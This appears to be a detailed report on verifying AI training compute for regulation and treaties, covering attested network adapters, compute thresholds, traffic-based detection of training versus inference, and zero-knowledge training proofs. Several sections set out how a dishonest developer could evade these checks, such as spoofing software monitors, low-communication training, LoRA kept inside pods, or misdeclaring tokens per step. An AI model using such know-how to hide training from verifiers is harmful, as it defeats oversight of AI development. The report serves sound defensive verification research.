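TNIC is the closest thing to this log that researchers have built in network hardware, but Giantsidi and colleagues designed it to keep groups of cloud servers working correctly even if some send false or contradictory messages. They used adapters based on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits can be changed after manufacture. In each adapter, a small circuit sits between the server's memory and the network, so every outgoing and incoming message passes through it.

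The circuit has two functions, Attest and Verify. Attest takes an outgoing message, adds the device's number and the next value of a counter for that connection, and computes an HMAC over them with a secret key that the two adapters share. The adapter sends the result with the message. At the other end, Verify repeats the calculation and checks that the counter has exactly the next value in the sequence. If message 7 arrives before message 6, the adapter rejects it. The receiving server can therefore detect missing, repeated or reordered messages.

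The team checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to break it. Tamarin confirmed that any message an adapter accepts came from a genuine TNIC device, and that the adapter had already accepted every earlier message on the same connection. The proof assumes perfect cryptography and devices that nobody has broken into. It also applies only to the model, so an error in the circuit could still break these guarantees. Because the proof covers only messages sent before one that arrived, a sender can go silent without breaking any of the proven rules, so TNIC would need heartbeats too.

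In a test with short messages, Attest took 23 microseconds on average, including 16 to move data between the server and the adapter. That was at least twice as fast as equivalent software in the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. Sending a message took 3 to 20 times as long as on the same type of adapter without the protection. The slowdown was greatest for long messages, because the HMAC has to process them from start to finish. Giantsidi and colleagues estimated that one adapter could support up to 32 connections at once, but a large training job may need many more.

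The team tested the log less directly. It did not have enough of the adapters for its full applications, so it ran them on ordinary servers and added delays to imitate TNIC. The simulated log could add 158,000 entries per second, compared with 790,000 for unprotected software. A usage log for 10,000 adapters needs only 33 entries per second across the whole site, so even a large error in the simulation would not matter here.

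TNIC authenticates individual messages. The receiver learns which adapter sent a message and the message's position in the sequence on that connection. TNIC's counters go up by one per message, whatever its size, so they don't show the total volume of data. The shared key is also unsuitable for an outside Verifier, since anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one. For outside users, Giantsidi and colleagues propose giving each device its own key pair and distributing the public key. A usage log would need the same.

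To authenticate totals, a designer would have to add a counter that sums the length of every message in both directions. The counter would have to include traffic that skips the Attest step, or the Prover could send data that way uncounted. The circuit would also need to freeze the reading at the end of each window, keep its sequence number through a power cut and sign the finished record. TNIC's circuit handles messages before the adapter adds network headers, so a counter there would not count them.

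Authenticating totals should also take far less work than authenticating messages. The adapter can add a message's length to a running sum without reading the message, so the delay on long messages would largely disappear, and the adapter would sign only once every five minutes. Deciding whom to trust would be harder. TNIC assumes that the adapter's manufacturer, the supplier of the circuit and the system's designer all trust one another, and the designer chooses the secret keys. In a compute log, the Prover could not fill any of these roles alone.

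## Checking a limit on total training compute

A legal threshold for AI training usually counts all the operations that went into one model, while a usage record gives hours and bytes. A Verifier can use the hours and an inventory of the accelerators to calculate the most operations a cluster could have performed. This upper bound is enough to show that a small cluster or a short run stayed under the threshold. The bytes do little to tighten the bound, because the same amount of traffic can accompany very different numbers of operations.

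### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU's threshold is still 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act. A developer may legally cross it, but the model is then presumed to belong to the class with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Commission can change the number through secondary legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

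California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations", and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Counsel Stack's online copy of the statute. Most of the duties apply only to developers that also have revenue above $500 million a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* explains that New York and Illinois have laws with shared scope and definitions. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, also requires an independent audit of each developer's safety practices. The audit does not cover machine records, though the auditor might find a compute log useful.

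The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists safety, security, copyright and training data as the subjects of the requests. The office could presumably request usage records in the same way if developers had any.

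### A ceiling from hours and hardware

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) let developers estimate their training compute from the hardware they used:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of accelerators, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one accelerator in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak the run achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 H100-hours. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, that comes to about 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

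A DPU log gives L and shows which adapters were active. An inventory gives the number of accelerators connected to those adapters, and the manufacturer publishes H. The log does not give U, so a cautious Verifier has to set it to 1, which assumes every chip ran at full speed throughout.

At full speed, a cluster of 16,384 H100s performs 1.62 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, or 4.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> over 30 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, a plausible figure for a large run, it performs 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> over the same period, which is still above the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The run would stay below the threshold only if utilisation were under 24 per cent. Without evidence about utilisation, the Verifier has to assume full speed, so it can confirm that a run on this cluster is below the threshold only if the run lasts no more than about a week.

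The table gives the longest run that duration alone can clear.

| H100 accelerators | Limit of 10<sup>25</sup> | Limit of 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 16,384 | 7.1 days | 71 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

These times may be too long, because they assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and nearly twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The Commission tells developers to count operations equally, whatever their precision, so a Verifier who cannot rule out 8-bit training has to halve every entry in the table.

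The "active seconds" in a record can be much shorter than the time the chips spent working, because accelerators keep computing between exchanges. The safe choice for L is therefore the whole period from the first exchange to the last. A server whose adapters carry no traffic all month can be left out, since eight H100s working alone for 30 days can perform at most 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or 0.2 per cent of the EU threshold. But a server that sends even one update has to count for the full month, because one short transfer could deliver a month's work to other machines.

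The Verifier also has to add up the ceilings of all sites that might be working together. A site with 1,000 H100s stays below the EU threshold for 117 days, but ten such sites training one model could cross it in 12 days. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, and conclude that a treaty may have to cover fairly small data centres.

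A run that exceeds the ceiling may still be below the threshold, but the Prover needs other evidence to show this, such as the site's electricity use. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing took place, then checking whether the declared work adds up to that total. They say the problems still to be solved include estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and the power it would draw.

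### From bytes to operations

Byte totals don't give a usable estimate of U, even though a busier cluster usually sends more data. The simplest form of distributed training, called "data-parallel" training, shows why. Each worker holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the text, which is divided into short pieces called tokens. It then calculates a small adjustment to each of the model's parameters, or weights. The workers average their adjustments, update their copies and begin the next step.

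The number of operations in a training step depends on the number of parameters, P, and the number of tokens that all workers together process in the step, B. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes about four more, so a step takes about 6PB operations. A whole run with D tokens takes about 6PD, a formula the Commission also accepts for some large language models.

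The traffic depends on P as well, but not on B. The adjustments form an update of P values, each b bytes long. In the ring method described earlier, each worker sends nearly twice the size of the update when there are many workers, or about 2bP bytes per step. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives

6PB / 2bP = 3B / b

The ratio of arithmetic to traffic doesn't depend on the model's size, because both grow in proportion to it, but it does depend on the number of tokens per step. If the workers process twice as many tokens before each exchange, they do twice the arithmetic for the same traffic. They can also take several steps between exchanges. With an exchange every k steps, the ratio becomes 3kB / b.

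The invented record from the first section is consistent with a wide range of compute totals. Suppose its adapter served one worker in a data-parallel job and sent 1,468 terabytes in 16-bit values, so b is 2. If the workers processed 4 million tokens per step and exchanged updates after every step, the whole job performed 8.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. If they processed 16 million tokens per step and exchanged updates every 100 steps, it performed 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or 400 times as many. The larger figure would require about 48,000 H100s at full speed for 20.5 hours, so the Verifier might be able to reject it, but only by checking the hardware inventory.

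A Prover who raises the ratio of operations to bytes too far may end up with a worse model for the same computing. Beyond some point, the model learns less per token from larger steps, and the copies of the model held by workers that rarely exchange updates can diverge. But the useful range of ratios is still far too wide for a byte total to measure operations.

### Models split across machines

The ratio 3B / b assumes that each worker is a single accelerator with its own adapter, that all exchanges cross the adapters, and that the workers do not compress their updates. It also assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Large training runs break several of these assumptions. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and an H100 commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory, so developers have to split each copy across accelerators.

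One way is to spread a copy of the model over the eight accelerators in a server. The accelerators exchange intermediate results over the server's internal links, and each adapter carries only an eighth of the update, or 2bP / 8 bytes per step. The cluster then performs eight times as many operations per byte an adapter sends.

In "fully sharded" training, each worker permanently stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest when it needs them. The workers pass the parameters around once to run the model and again to work out the adjustments, then combine the adjustments. If all this traffic crosses the adapters, each worker sends about 3bP bytes per step, compared with 2bP in the plain version. If memory is so short that the workers split each step into eight portions and repeat the exchanges for each one, each worker sends about 24bP, or 12 times as much as in the plain version,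 although the amount of arithmetic they do is the same in all three cases.

Model size matters again in a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. The number of operations depends on the parameters in use, while the update covers all of them. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters per token, the cluster performs a tenth as many operations per byte of update traffic as it would if the model used them all. Routing tokens to different parts of the model adds more traffic.

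A Verifier could ask the Prover to declare all these settings, and could then predict the traffic from them and compare the prediction with the log. This would catch a careless false declaration. In the invented case below, a Prover trains a dense model for 30 days on the cluster of 16,384 H100s, with each copy of the model spread over eight accelerators, and misstates only the number of tokens per step.

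| | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens per step | 16 million | 32 million |
| Steps | 1.19 million | 1.19 million |
| Bytes sent per adapter | 42 petabytes | 42 petabytes |
| Average utilisation | 19% | 38% |
| Total operations | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The log matches the declaration exactly, although the real run is well over the EU threshold. The error is also much larger than the 30 per cent margin the Commission allows in developers' own estimates. A utilisation of 19 per cent might make the Verifier suspicious, since few companies would choose to leave four-fifths of their capacity unused, but slow storage or badly tuned software could also explain it. The Verifier cannot tell from the traffic totals which explanation is correct.

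### Several jobs, one model

Even a perfect count of the operations in each job would not show whether a model had crossed the EU threshold. A developer could train a model in four jobs of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each, months apart and on different clusters. Each job would be well below the threshold, but the model's total would be 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The Commission counts some computing that does not look like training, such as generating private synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing behind all 100 counts. The Commission leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of "reward models", which score another model's answers. It also leaves out the training of a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from. So if two jobs have the same hours and traffic,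 one may count and the other may not, depending on what the developer did with the results.

The Prover would therefore have to declare each job's purpose, the machines and reporting windows it used, and the claimed number of operations. It would also have to identify the model, which it could do without revealing the weights by giving one commitment to them at the start of the job and another at the end. If the starting commitment of job 2 equals the final commitment of job 1, both jobs belong to the same model and the Verifier adds their operations. When a developer merges two models, the operations of both count toward the total. A zero-knowledge proof might let the Prover show that the sum is below the limit without disclosing the individual figures.

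These links would depend on the Prover honestly declaring the weights each job started from. A Prover could load the weights from an earlier job and claim to have started from scratch, and the traffic could look the same either way. To catch this, the Verifier would need something like Shavit's method of retraining part of the run from the declared weights.

The same declarations would also have to cover models that one company trains and another modifies. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model legally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. If the original took 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The Verifier cannot tell from the second company's log whether it exceeded the threshold without knowing which model it started from and how much compute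 the first company used.

The Prover could also leave a job out of its declarations entirely. The compute accounting from the first section could rule this out, but it would have to be strict. At full speed, 10<sup>25</sup> operations take about 117,000 chip-days (days of work by one H100), so the unaccounted time must be less than that. The 16,384-chip cluster has 491,520 chip-days in a month, so its owner would have to account for at least 76 per cent of them. For a site with 100,000 chips, which has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, the figure is 99.7 per cent.

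## Telling training from inference by network traffic

The owner of a large site could meet such strict accounting more easily if it could exclude the machines that only answer users' requests. The Verifier would first need evidence that nobody is training a large model on them. Network traffic can provide some, because copies of a model exchange far more data during training than when serving users. By one estimate, they exchange about 100,000 times as much, so even a crude count should detect the difference. Usage records are therefore better suited to telling training from inference than to counting operations, although some kinds of training produce little traffic and some inference produces a lot.

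### Why training needs more traffic

A company with a popular model runs many copies of it. Each copy receives requests and returns answers without needing to communicate with the others. Copies in training, as in the data-parallel method described earlier, have to combine their updates regularly, or they would become separate models, each trained on only a fraction of the text.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Their estimate concerns the traffic that enters or leaves a pod, a group of closely linked machines that holds one copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, an update takes up 1.342 terabytes. If a pod sends and receives that much in each training step, and a step lasts ten seconds, its traffic is

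2 × 1.342 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> bytes per second

For inference, they assumed a pod of 72 GPUs that each handle 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> bytes per second

They round these results to 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>6</sup>. Step length is the least certain input, but even with 100-second steps, training would need almost 20,000 times as much traffic as inference.

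Scher and Thiergart had already identified bandwidth limits as an especially promising way to tell what chips are doing. They thought classifying a chip's work from its power consumption would probably be difficult if the operator were a well-resourced state, but possibly feasible, especially with temporary access to the operator's code. An operator can disguise a chip's power draw, but copies of a model must exchange data to learn from one another.

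### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tested the idea on hardware. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, supervised them. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link, with two Nvidia A100 GPUs in each. A small program on each server reported the network counters every 15 seconds, and the team mostly used five-minute averages.

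| Workload | Model | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Training, mixture of experts | Mixtral 3.7B | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
| Text inference | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Less than image generation |

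Training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference and nearly 3,000 times as much as image generation at its peaks. The team set one alarm at 1 megabyte per second and another at 2 gigabytes in an hour. All the training runs exceeded the first limit, but no inference run did once its model had loaded.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also considered a hard cap of 1 megabyte per second. One of their ordinary training runs moved more than 10 terabytes between the servers. Transferring that much data takes about an hour and a half at 2 gigabytes per second, but would take 116 days under the cap.

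The alarm level would be too low for a production cluster. The image service received only one request every two seconds, and at twice that rate its peaks would probably have set off the alarm. The team's estimate for a busy 72-GPU pod, 1.4 megabytes per second, is also above the alarm level. The team suggests a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second (0.125 to 1.25 megabytes per second), which a Prover could negotiate upwards by showing that its services need more.

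A dishonest Prover would use that negotiation to seek a limit high enough to allow training. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, proposes a limit of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction for a 72-GPU pod, to allow for requests that contain many images. At that speed, a pod could send a full update for a 671-billion-parameter model in about three hours, compared with more than two weeks at 1 megabyte per second. The 1-gigabit figure comes from an appendix that an AI research tool generated, and Lucid has not yet built or tested the design.

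The experiment also covered only a narrow range of workloads. The models fitted on one or two GPUs, while production services often spread a model over dozens. The team did not test the small experiments that take up much of an AI developer's computing, or uses outside AI such as weather simulation. Weather simulations exchange data between machines throughout a run, so counting bytes might well misclassify them as training.

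### Low-communication training

The main threat to this method is training that exchanges updates rarely. The best-known version is DiLoCo, published in 2023. All groups of accelerators start a round with the same weights, θ. Group i trains on its own for k steps and arrives at weights θ<sub>i</sub>. The groups then exchange the differences θ − θ<sub>i</sub>, average them, use the average to adjust θ and start the next round. Each exchange is about as large as an ordinary one but happens only once every k steps.

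Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B this way with an exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and the model continued to learn. The link was idle most of the time, with occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second. The alarm still detected the run because the spikes were more than 100 times the limit.

The five-minute records described earlier would also show it. A window averaging 0.15 gigabytes per second contains 45 gigabytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the text service. A daily total would obscure the spikes, but shorter windows reveal more about the Prover's business.

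With the same saving from exchanging only every 500 steps, training in the 671-billion-parameter estimate would still average about 370 times as much traffic as inference. To reduce the average to that of inference, the groups would have to wait about three weeks between exchanges, and by then their copies of the model would probably have diverged too much to combine well.

Those figures assume that the groups send full 16-bit updates. Compressing the updates would shrink the margin, and so would spreading each exchange over a longer period to avoid spikes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only a basic version of DiLoCo, and they say they don't know whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic. The margin also shrinks as the limit rises, because the Prover only has to stay under the limit, which may be far above the traffic of an ordinary service.

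Limiting the size of pods would help, because in DiLoCo each group has to hold a complete copy of the model. Lucid Computing notes that training usually takes 6 to 10 times as much fast memory as inference. In its example, a pod is just large enough to serve a model of 6 trillion parameters, and holding a model ten times larger during training would take 36 to 71 such pods. The machines would therefore have to exchange intermediate results across the slow links at every step.

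Lucid estimates that an operator under these limits would need at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long, to train the larger model. The estimate comes from the same AI-generated appendix and falls in proportion as the traffic limit rises. It also assumes that a randomising router decides which pod receives each request, so that pods cannot easily send data to one another. Lucid claims this protection only for models larger than current frontier models. A smaller model may fit in one pod's memory, in which case the argument fails.

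### Why the count should move to the DPU

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their monitor "trivially spoofable". It was a program on the Prover's servers, so the Prover could have edited the readings before anyone saw them. They say hiding a violation would take an average developer little effort. They recommend hardware-based attestation that the readings are genuine and that the monitor covers every link between servers.

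A DPU with attested firmware could provide the first of these, because it counts traffic outside the server's operating system and signs the totals. It would also fix a weakness in the prototype. The prototype's main alarm checked only the rate at the end of each 15-second interval, so a short burst between checks could go undetected until it triggered the hourly limit. With a signed running total, the difference between the first and last readings would include every burst.

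According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, a 2026 prototype by the engineering firm Amodo Design uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of each compute tray. This suggests DPUs could enforce a bandwidth limit as well as report whether the Prover kept to it.

The counters on the GPUs themselves are a weaker choice. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress them, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. But attesting the DPU's firmware doesn't prove that the monitor covers every link, because the Prover may have links that bypass the DPU. The prototype had the same problem, since its monitor covered only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside the server.

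### Inference that looks like training

The contrast between training and inference holds at the edge of a pod, but a DPU sits at the edge of a server. If a service splits one copy of a model over several servers, those servers must pass intermediate results to one another for every token. If the model represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers, one server sends the next about 16 kilobytes per token, thousands of times the size of the token. At 10,000 tokens per second, that is 164 megabytes per second, over 160 times the experiment's alarm level. The traffic total from that server's DPU would look like training even though the operator had done nothing wrong.

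To avoid this false alarm, the Verifier has to count only traffic that leaves the pod. It could place the counter on the pod's outward link, as Lucid proposes, or have each DPU keep separate totals for machines inside and outside the pod. Rack-sized systems make this simpler. When a copy fits in one rack, its internal traffic bypasses the adapters, so they carry mainly the traffic the Verifier wants to count.

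Peer counts don't reliably distinguish training from inference, just as they reveal little about the size of a job. A pod of 18 servers may show 17 peers per adapter while only answering requests, and copies of a model in training may show hardly any. The byte total is harder to disguise this way, because a training update has to leave the pod whichever route it takes.

Loading a model causes another kind of false alarm. Llama 2 70B is 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form, which is more than the entire low-communication training run sent between the two servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or making the Prover load models through a server that the Verifier trusts. They also note that a load moves data in only one direction, while training sends it both ways. Usage records list bytes sent and received separately, so they would often show the difference. The invented record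 from the first section does not look like a load, because it lists nearly equal amounts sent (1,468 terabytes) and received (1,471 terabytes).

False alarms would weaken a treaty even if inspectors could eventually explain each one. Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that cheating becomes more attractive if a state can pass off what the inspectors find as a malfunction. But if states treat every anomaly as cheating, the agreement may collapse over technical faults. Both sides would therefore need to first test the alarm on ordinary services and agree how to investigate when it goes off.

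### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference. A model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to train the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that most of this work is inference, and they leave open whether a traffic limit would prevent it. The machines that produce the answers need the new weights from time to time, so their records might show repeated loads. But the operator could deliver new weights less often, and the Verifier would have to tell these loads from routine updates to a commercial service.

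California's legal threshold includes the computing used for reinforcement learning, so a site could have traffic typical of inference while much of its work counted towards the total for a model in training.

Developers can also train a small addition to a model and leave the original weights alone. The most common method is LoRA. A table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two much thinner tables, which might measure 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Training changes only the 262,144 numbers in the thin tables, so the update is 256 times smaller.

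If copies of the 671-billion-parameter model exchanged updates of that size at every step, their traffic would still be about 700 times that of inference. But many LoRA jobs fit in one pod, as does the training of small enough models, so their updates never have to leave it. Traffic limits don't restrict this work, though each pod can't do much of it. By the calculation in the last section, 72 H100s at full speed would need about four and a half years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though newer chips would take less time.

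That gap may be tolerable for a rule against training new frontier models, but a rule against modifying dangerous models would need another kind of check, because a small modification can change what a model can do or which requests it refuses.

### Readings from the chips

An alternative is to monitor the accelerators themselves, which can reveal training that stays inside a pod. NVIDIA's monitoring interface, NVML, reports readings such as a GPU's power use, and researchers have trained classifiers to recognise training from them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari reliably detected language-model training from one reading per second when the operator was not trying to hide it.

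Researchers have also begun to run tests on disguised work, which Ansari found missing in April. The data for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) include 93 training workloads, 59 of which the researchers disguised as inference or as something other than machine learning. They trained the classifier on more than 1,400 labelled records totalling over 100 hours. But a good classifier cannot make up for false readings, and the operator's software normally collects the readings.

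*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* therefore uses a physical probe. The team recorded 1,610 traces, 680 of them from workloads meant to deceive. One disguise mixed small LoRA updates into ordinary inference, which hid one of the usual signs of training but slowed the training. A byte counter may miss this disguise too if the updates stay inside the pod.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current that a GPU draws. In some runs, training and inference share a chip, with training assigned a quarter, half or three-quarters of the work. The study uses 23.4 hours of continuous recordings because a forbidden job may start and stop during hours of permitted work. All its AI workloads use a model with only 168 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large models.

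Monfared and colleagues explore a check that does not require trusting the server or the GPU. The Verifier sends the GPU a difficult calculation and times the answer, which may arrive late if the GPU is busy with something else. This could help test a claim that machines are idle, but it would not show whether a busy machine is training a model or serving one. The team presents the timings as indications, without a cryptographic guarantee.

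### Whether a coarse check is enough

Even a perfect test for training would not check most of the rules that Cankaya's working paper gives as examples of what the United States and China might agree on. Developers would have to report their AI systems during and after training, get approval before using them, keep the systems' written reasoning open to monitoring, and refuse certain uses. Cankaya expects totals such as a model's training compute, or the share of computing spent on training, would not be enough to guard against covert development or deployment.

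Cankaya is right about most of these rules, because an approved model and a secret one of the same size can produce the same number of bytes of traffic, and so can a permitted and a forbidden use of the same model. He would have network taps record hashed traffic, rather than rely on traffic totals, so that the Verifier can later check random samples of the work itself. He wants evidence that identifies every run of a model, and he asks whether that is "trying too much".

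Sarbakysh and Moskvin have the narrower aim of building confidence within one country, so they relax their security requirements. They estimate that a simple software version would take a couple of person-weeks to deploy. Nobody would need to see the content of the traffic, and the method would not rule out stronger checks.

The case for traffic limits is persuasive when the rule is that certain declared machines must not help train a large new model. Ordinary training produces so much more traffic than inference that a count could be wrong by a factor of ten and still give the right answer. A regulator could use that result to decide which sites to inspect, and a company could use it to support a public promise. Between rival states, a log showing little traffic would be weaker evidence, because a state with enough at stake could invest in training methods that nobody has tested against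 these limits. Lucid Computing presents its traffic limits as a first phase, to be followed by a full system that taps the network and re-runs samples of the work.

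## Signing hashes of the traffic as well as totals

Signing a hash of the traffic as well as the total would tie the record to one exact sequence of bytes, whereas many kinds of work can produce the same total. The Verifier could later choose a moment at random and ask the Prover to show that the declared work produces exactly the data that crossed the cable. The DPU would hash the traffic in small pieces and add the Merkle root of those hashes to the usage record, lengthening the 300-byte record described earlier by only 32 bytes. The data would stay on the site. However, it is difficult for the Prover to prove what the hashed bytes were without showing them to anyone.

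Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang's *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) describes a protocol that would do this for a whole training run. They have measured a few of its parts and estimated the rest, but nobody has yet run it from start to finish.

### Fixing the run in advance

Before training starts, the Prover writes a complete description of one training step. It covers the model's layers, the number format, the pattern of exchanges between machines and the random seed that shuffles the data. The Prover then publishes one commitment:

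commitment = hash(hash(description), root(data), root(initial weights))

The Verifier sees only the commitment. It may be able to infer the number of layers and the model's rough size, but the rest of the design stays private. The Prover can't later swap the data or alter the model, because the new versions would not match the commitment.

The commitment doesn't show that the machines ever ran the program it describes, so the Verifier picks random items from the committed data. The Prover trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description. Because the Verifier chooses the items after the commitment, the Prover can't prepare this step in advance.

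In the run itself, each layer takes in a table of numbers and passes another to the next layer. At every step, the accelerators hash six of these tables per layer and link the roots in a chain, much like the chain of usage records. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the accelerators would hash about 35 gigabytes per step.

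The Prover makes all these hashes itself, so it could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. A separate witness, either the DPU in each server or a network tap on the cables, therefore hashes the data that passes between servers. An invented run would have to match those hashes too.

### Challenge and proof

The Verifier uses a secret random seed to decide which steps and numbers to check. It commits to the seed before training and reveals it only after the Prover's chain of hashes is final. A Prover who knew the seed earlier could cheat on the steps and numbers the Verifier would not check.

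Suppose a small model runs on two machines. The first multiplies its inputs by its weights, sets any negative results to zero and sends the results to the second. The Verifier asks about one of those results. The Prover loads the weights it saved at that step, reruns the calculation and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Here the proof shows that:

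- the inputs and weights belong to the roots the Prover published during training;
- multiplying them gives the result the Prover committed to;
- setting negative results to zero gives the number the machine sent;
- that number appears at the right place in the message the witness hashed.

Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The new protocol avoids most of that overhead because ordinary accelerators do the computing outside the proof, which checks only a sample of the results. Even so, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step of the 405-billion-parameter model would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Checking a single operation would take about 20 seconds and cost $12.

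### What a sample can miss

For most tables, the protocol checks 4,605 random entries. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, each draw has a 99 per cent chance of missing them, so the chance that every draw misses is

0.99<sup>4605</sup> ≈ 8 × 10<sup>−21</sup>

This agrees with the paper's figure of 10<sup>−20</sup>, but the result depends heavily on what share of the entries are wrong. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, the same sample misses them all 1 per cent of the time, and if 0.01 per cent are wrong, it misses them all 63 per cent of the time. The paper does not establish how small a change could still help someone cheat.

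The calculation also covers only one table in one step, and the Verifier first has to pick a step in which the Prover cheated. If 1 per cent of steps are false and the Verifier samples 1,000, the chance of missing them all is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 4 in 100,000. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the same sample has a 1 per cent chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore claim only that the protocol detects bulk cheating, and do not claim that it certifies every step.

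Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, or 14 per cent of the $100 million training budget the paper assumes. The paper suggests spending $326,000 on checks, which would pay for only ten full steps and 10,600 smaller checks. If 1 per cent of steps were false, checking ten full steps would miss the cheating nine times out of ten. The smaller checks would improve the odds of catching it by an amount that depends on how much of each false step is wrong.

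The Prover must also be able to answer questions about old steps. One copy of the weights is 810 gigabytes, and the paper suggests keeping the last 100 copies, or 81 terabytes. At one second per step, those copies cover less than two minutes of training. To answer questions about the whole run, the Prover would have to keep every copy (81 petabytes for 100,000 steps) or rerun the training from an earlier saved point. If it cannot produce the data for a sampled step, it fails the check.

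### A running count of operations

The Prover can also commit in advance to a ceiling on the run's total computing, such as the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The private description determines how many operations each step takes. If F(t) is the total after step t, the proof for that step also shows that

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, and F(t) ≤ ceiling

The Verifier would no longer have to guess how hard the chips were working, which it must do when it has only an inventory of the chips and the hours they ran.

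A ceiling is also cheaper to check than the rest of the protocol, because the main ways of exceeding it are easy to detect. A larger model doesn't match the committed description, and extra steps cause more exchanges than the Prover declared, which the witness can count. If the Prover trains on α times as much data as it committed to, Q random checks of the inputs expose it with probability 1 − α<sup>−Q</sup>. Seven checks catch a doubling with 99 per cent probability. The paper estimates that checking a ceiling costs $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

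Hashes should also expose the hypothetical Prover who declared 16 million tokens per step but used 32 million, which byte totals could not reveal. Averaging an update over twice as many tokens changes its values, so traffic from a rerun of the declared step would not match the signed hashes.

The count could still leave out earlier training, a gap described in the section on compute limits. The Prover commits to its starting weights, but the basic protocol doesn't prove that they are random. The paper mentions a check on the origin of the weights as a later upgrade.

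### The auditor's tap and the attested DPU

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer that the auditor install its own tap on the cables between servers. They rank the alternative, an attested SmartNIC whose firmware hashes the traffic and signs the root, as weaker because it offers less protection against an adversary who can corrupt its firmware or supply chain. However, the SmartNIC can work with equipment clusters already have. They would let early adopters use it while a standard for taps develops, and eventually require taps everywhere.

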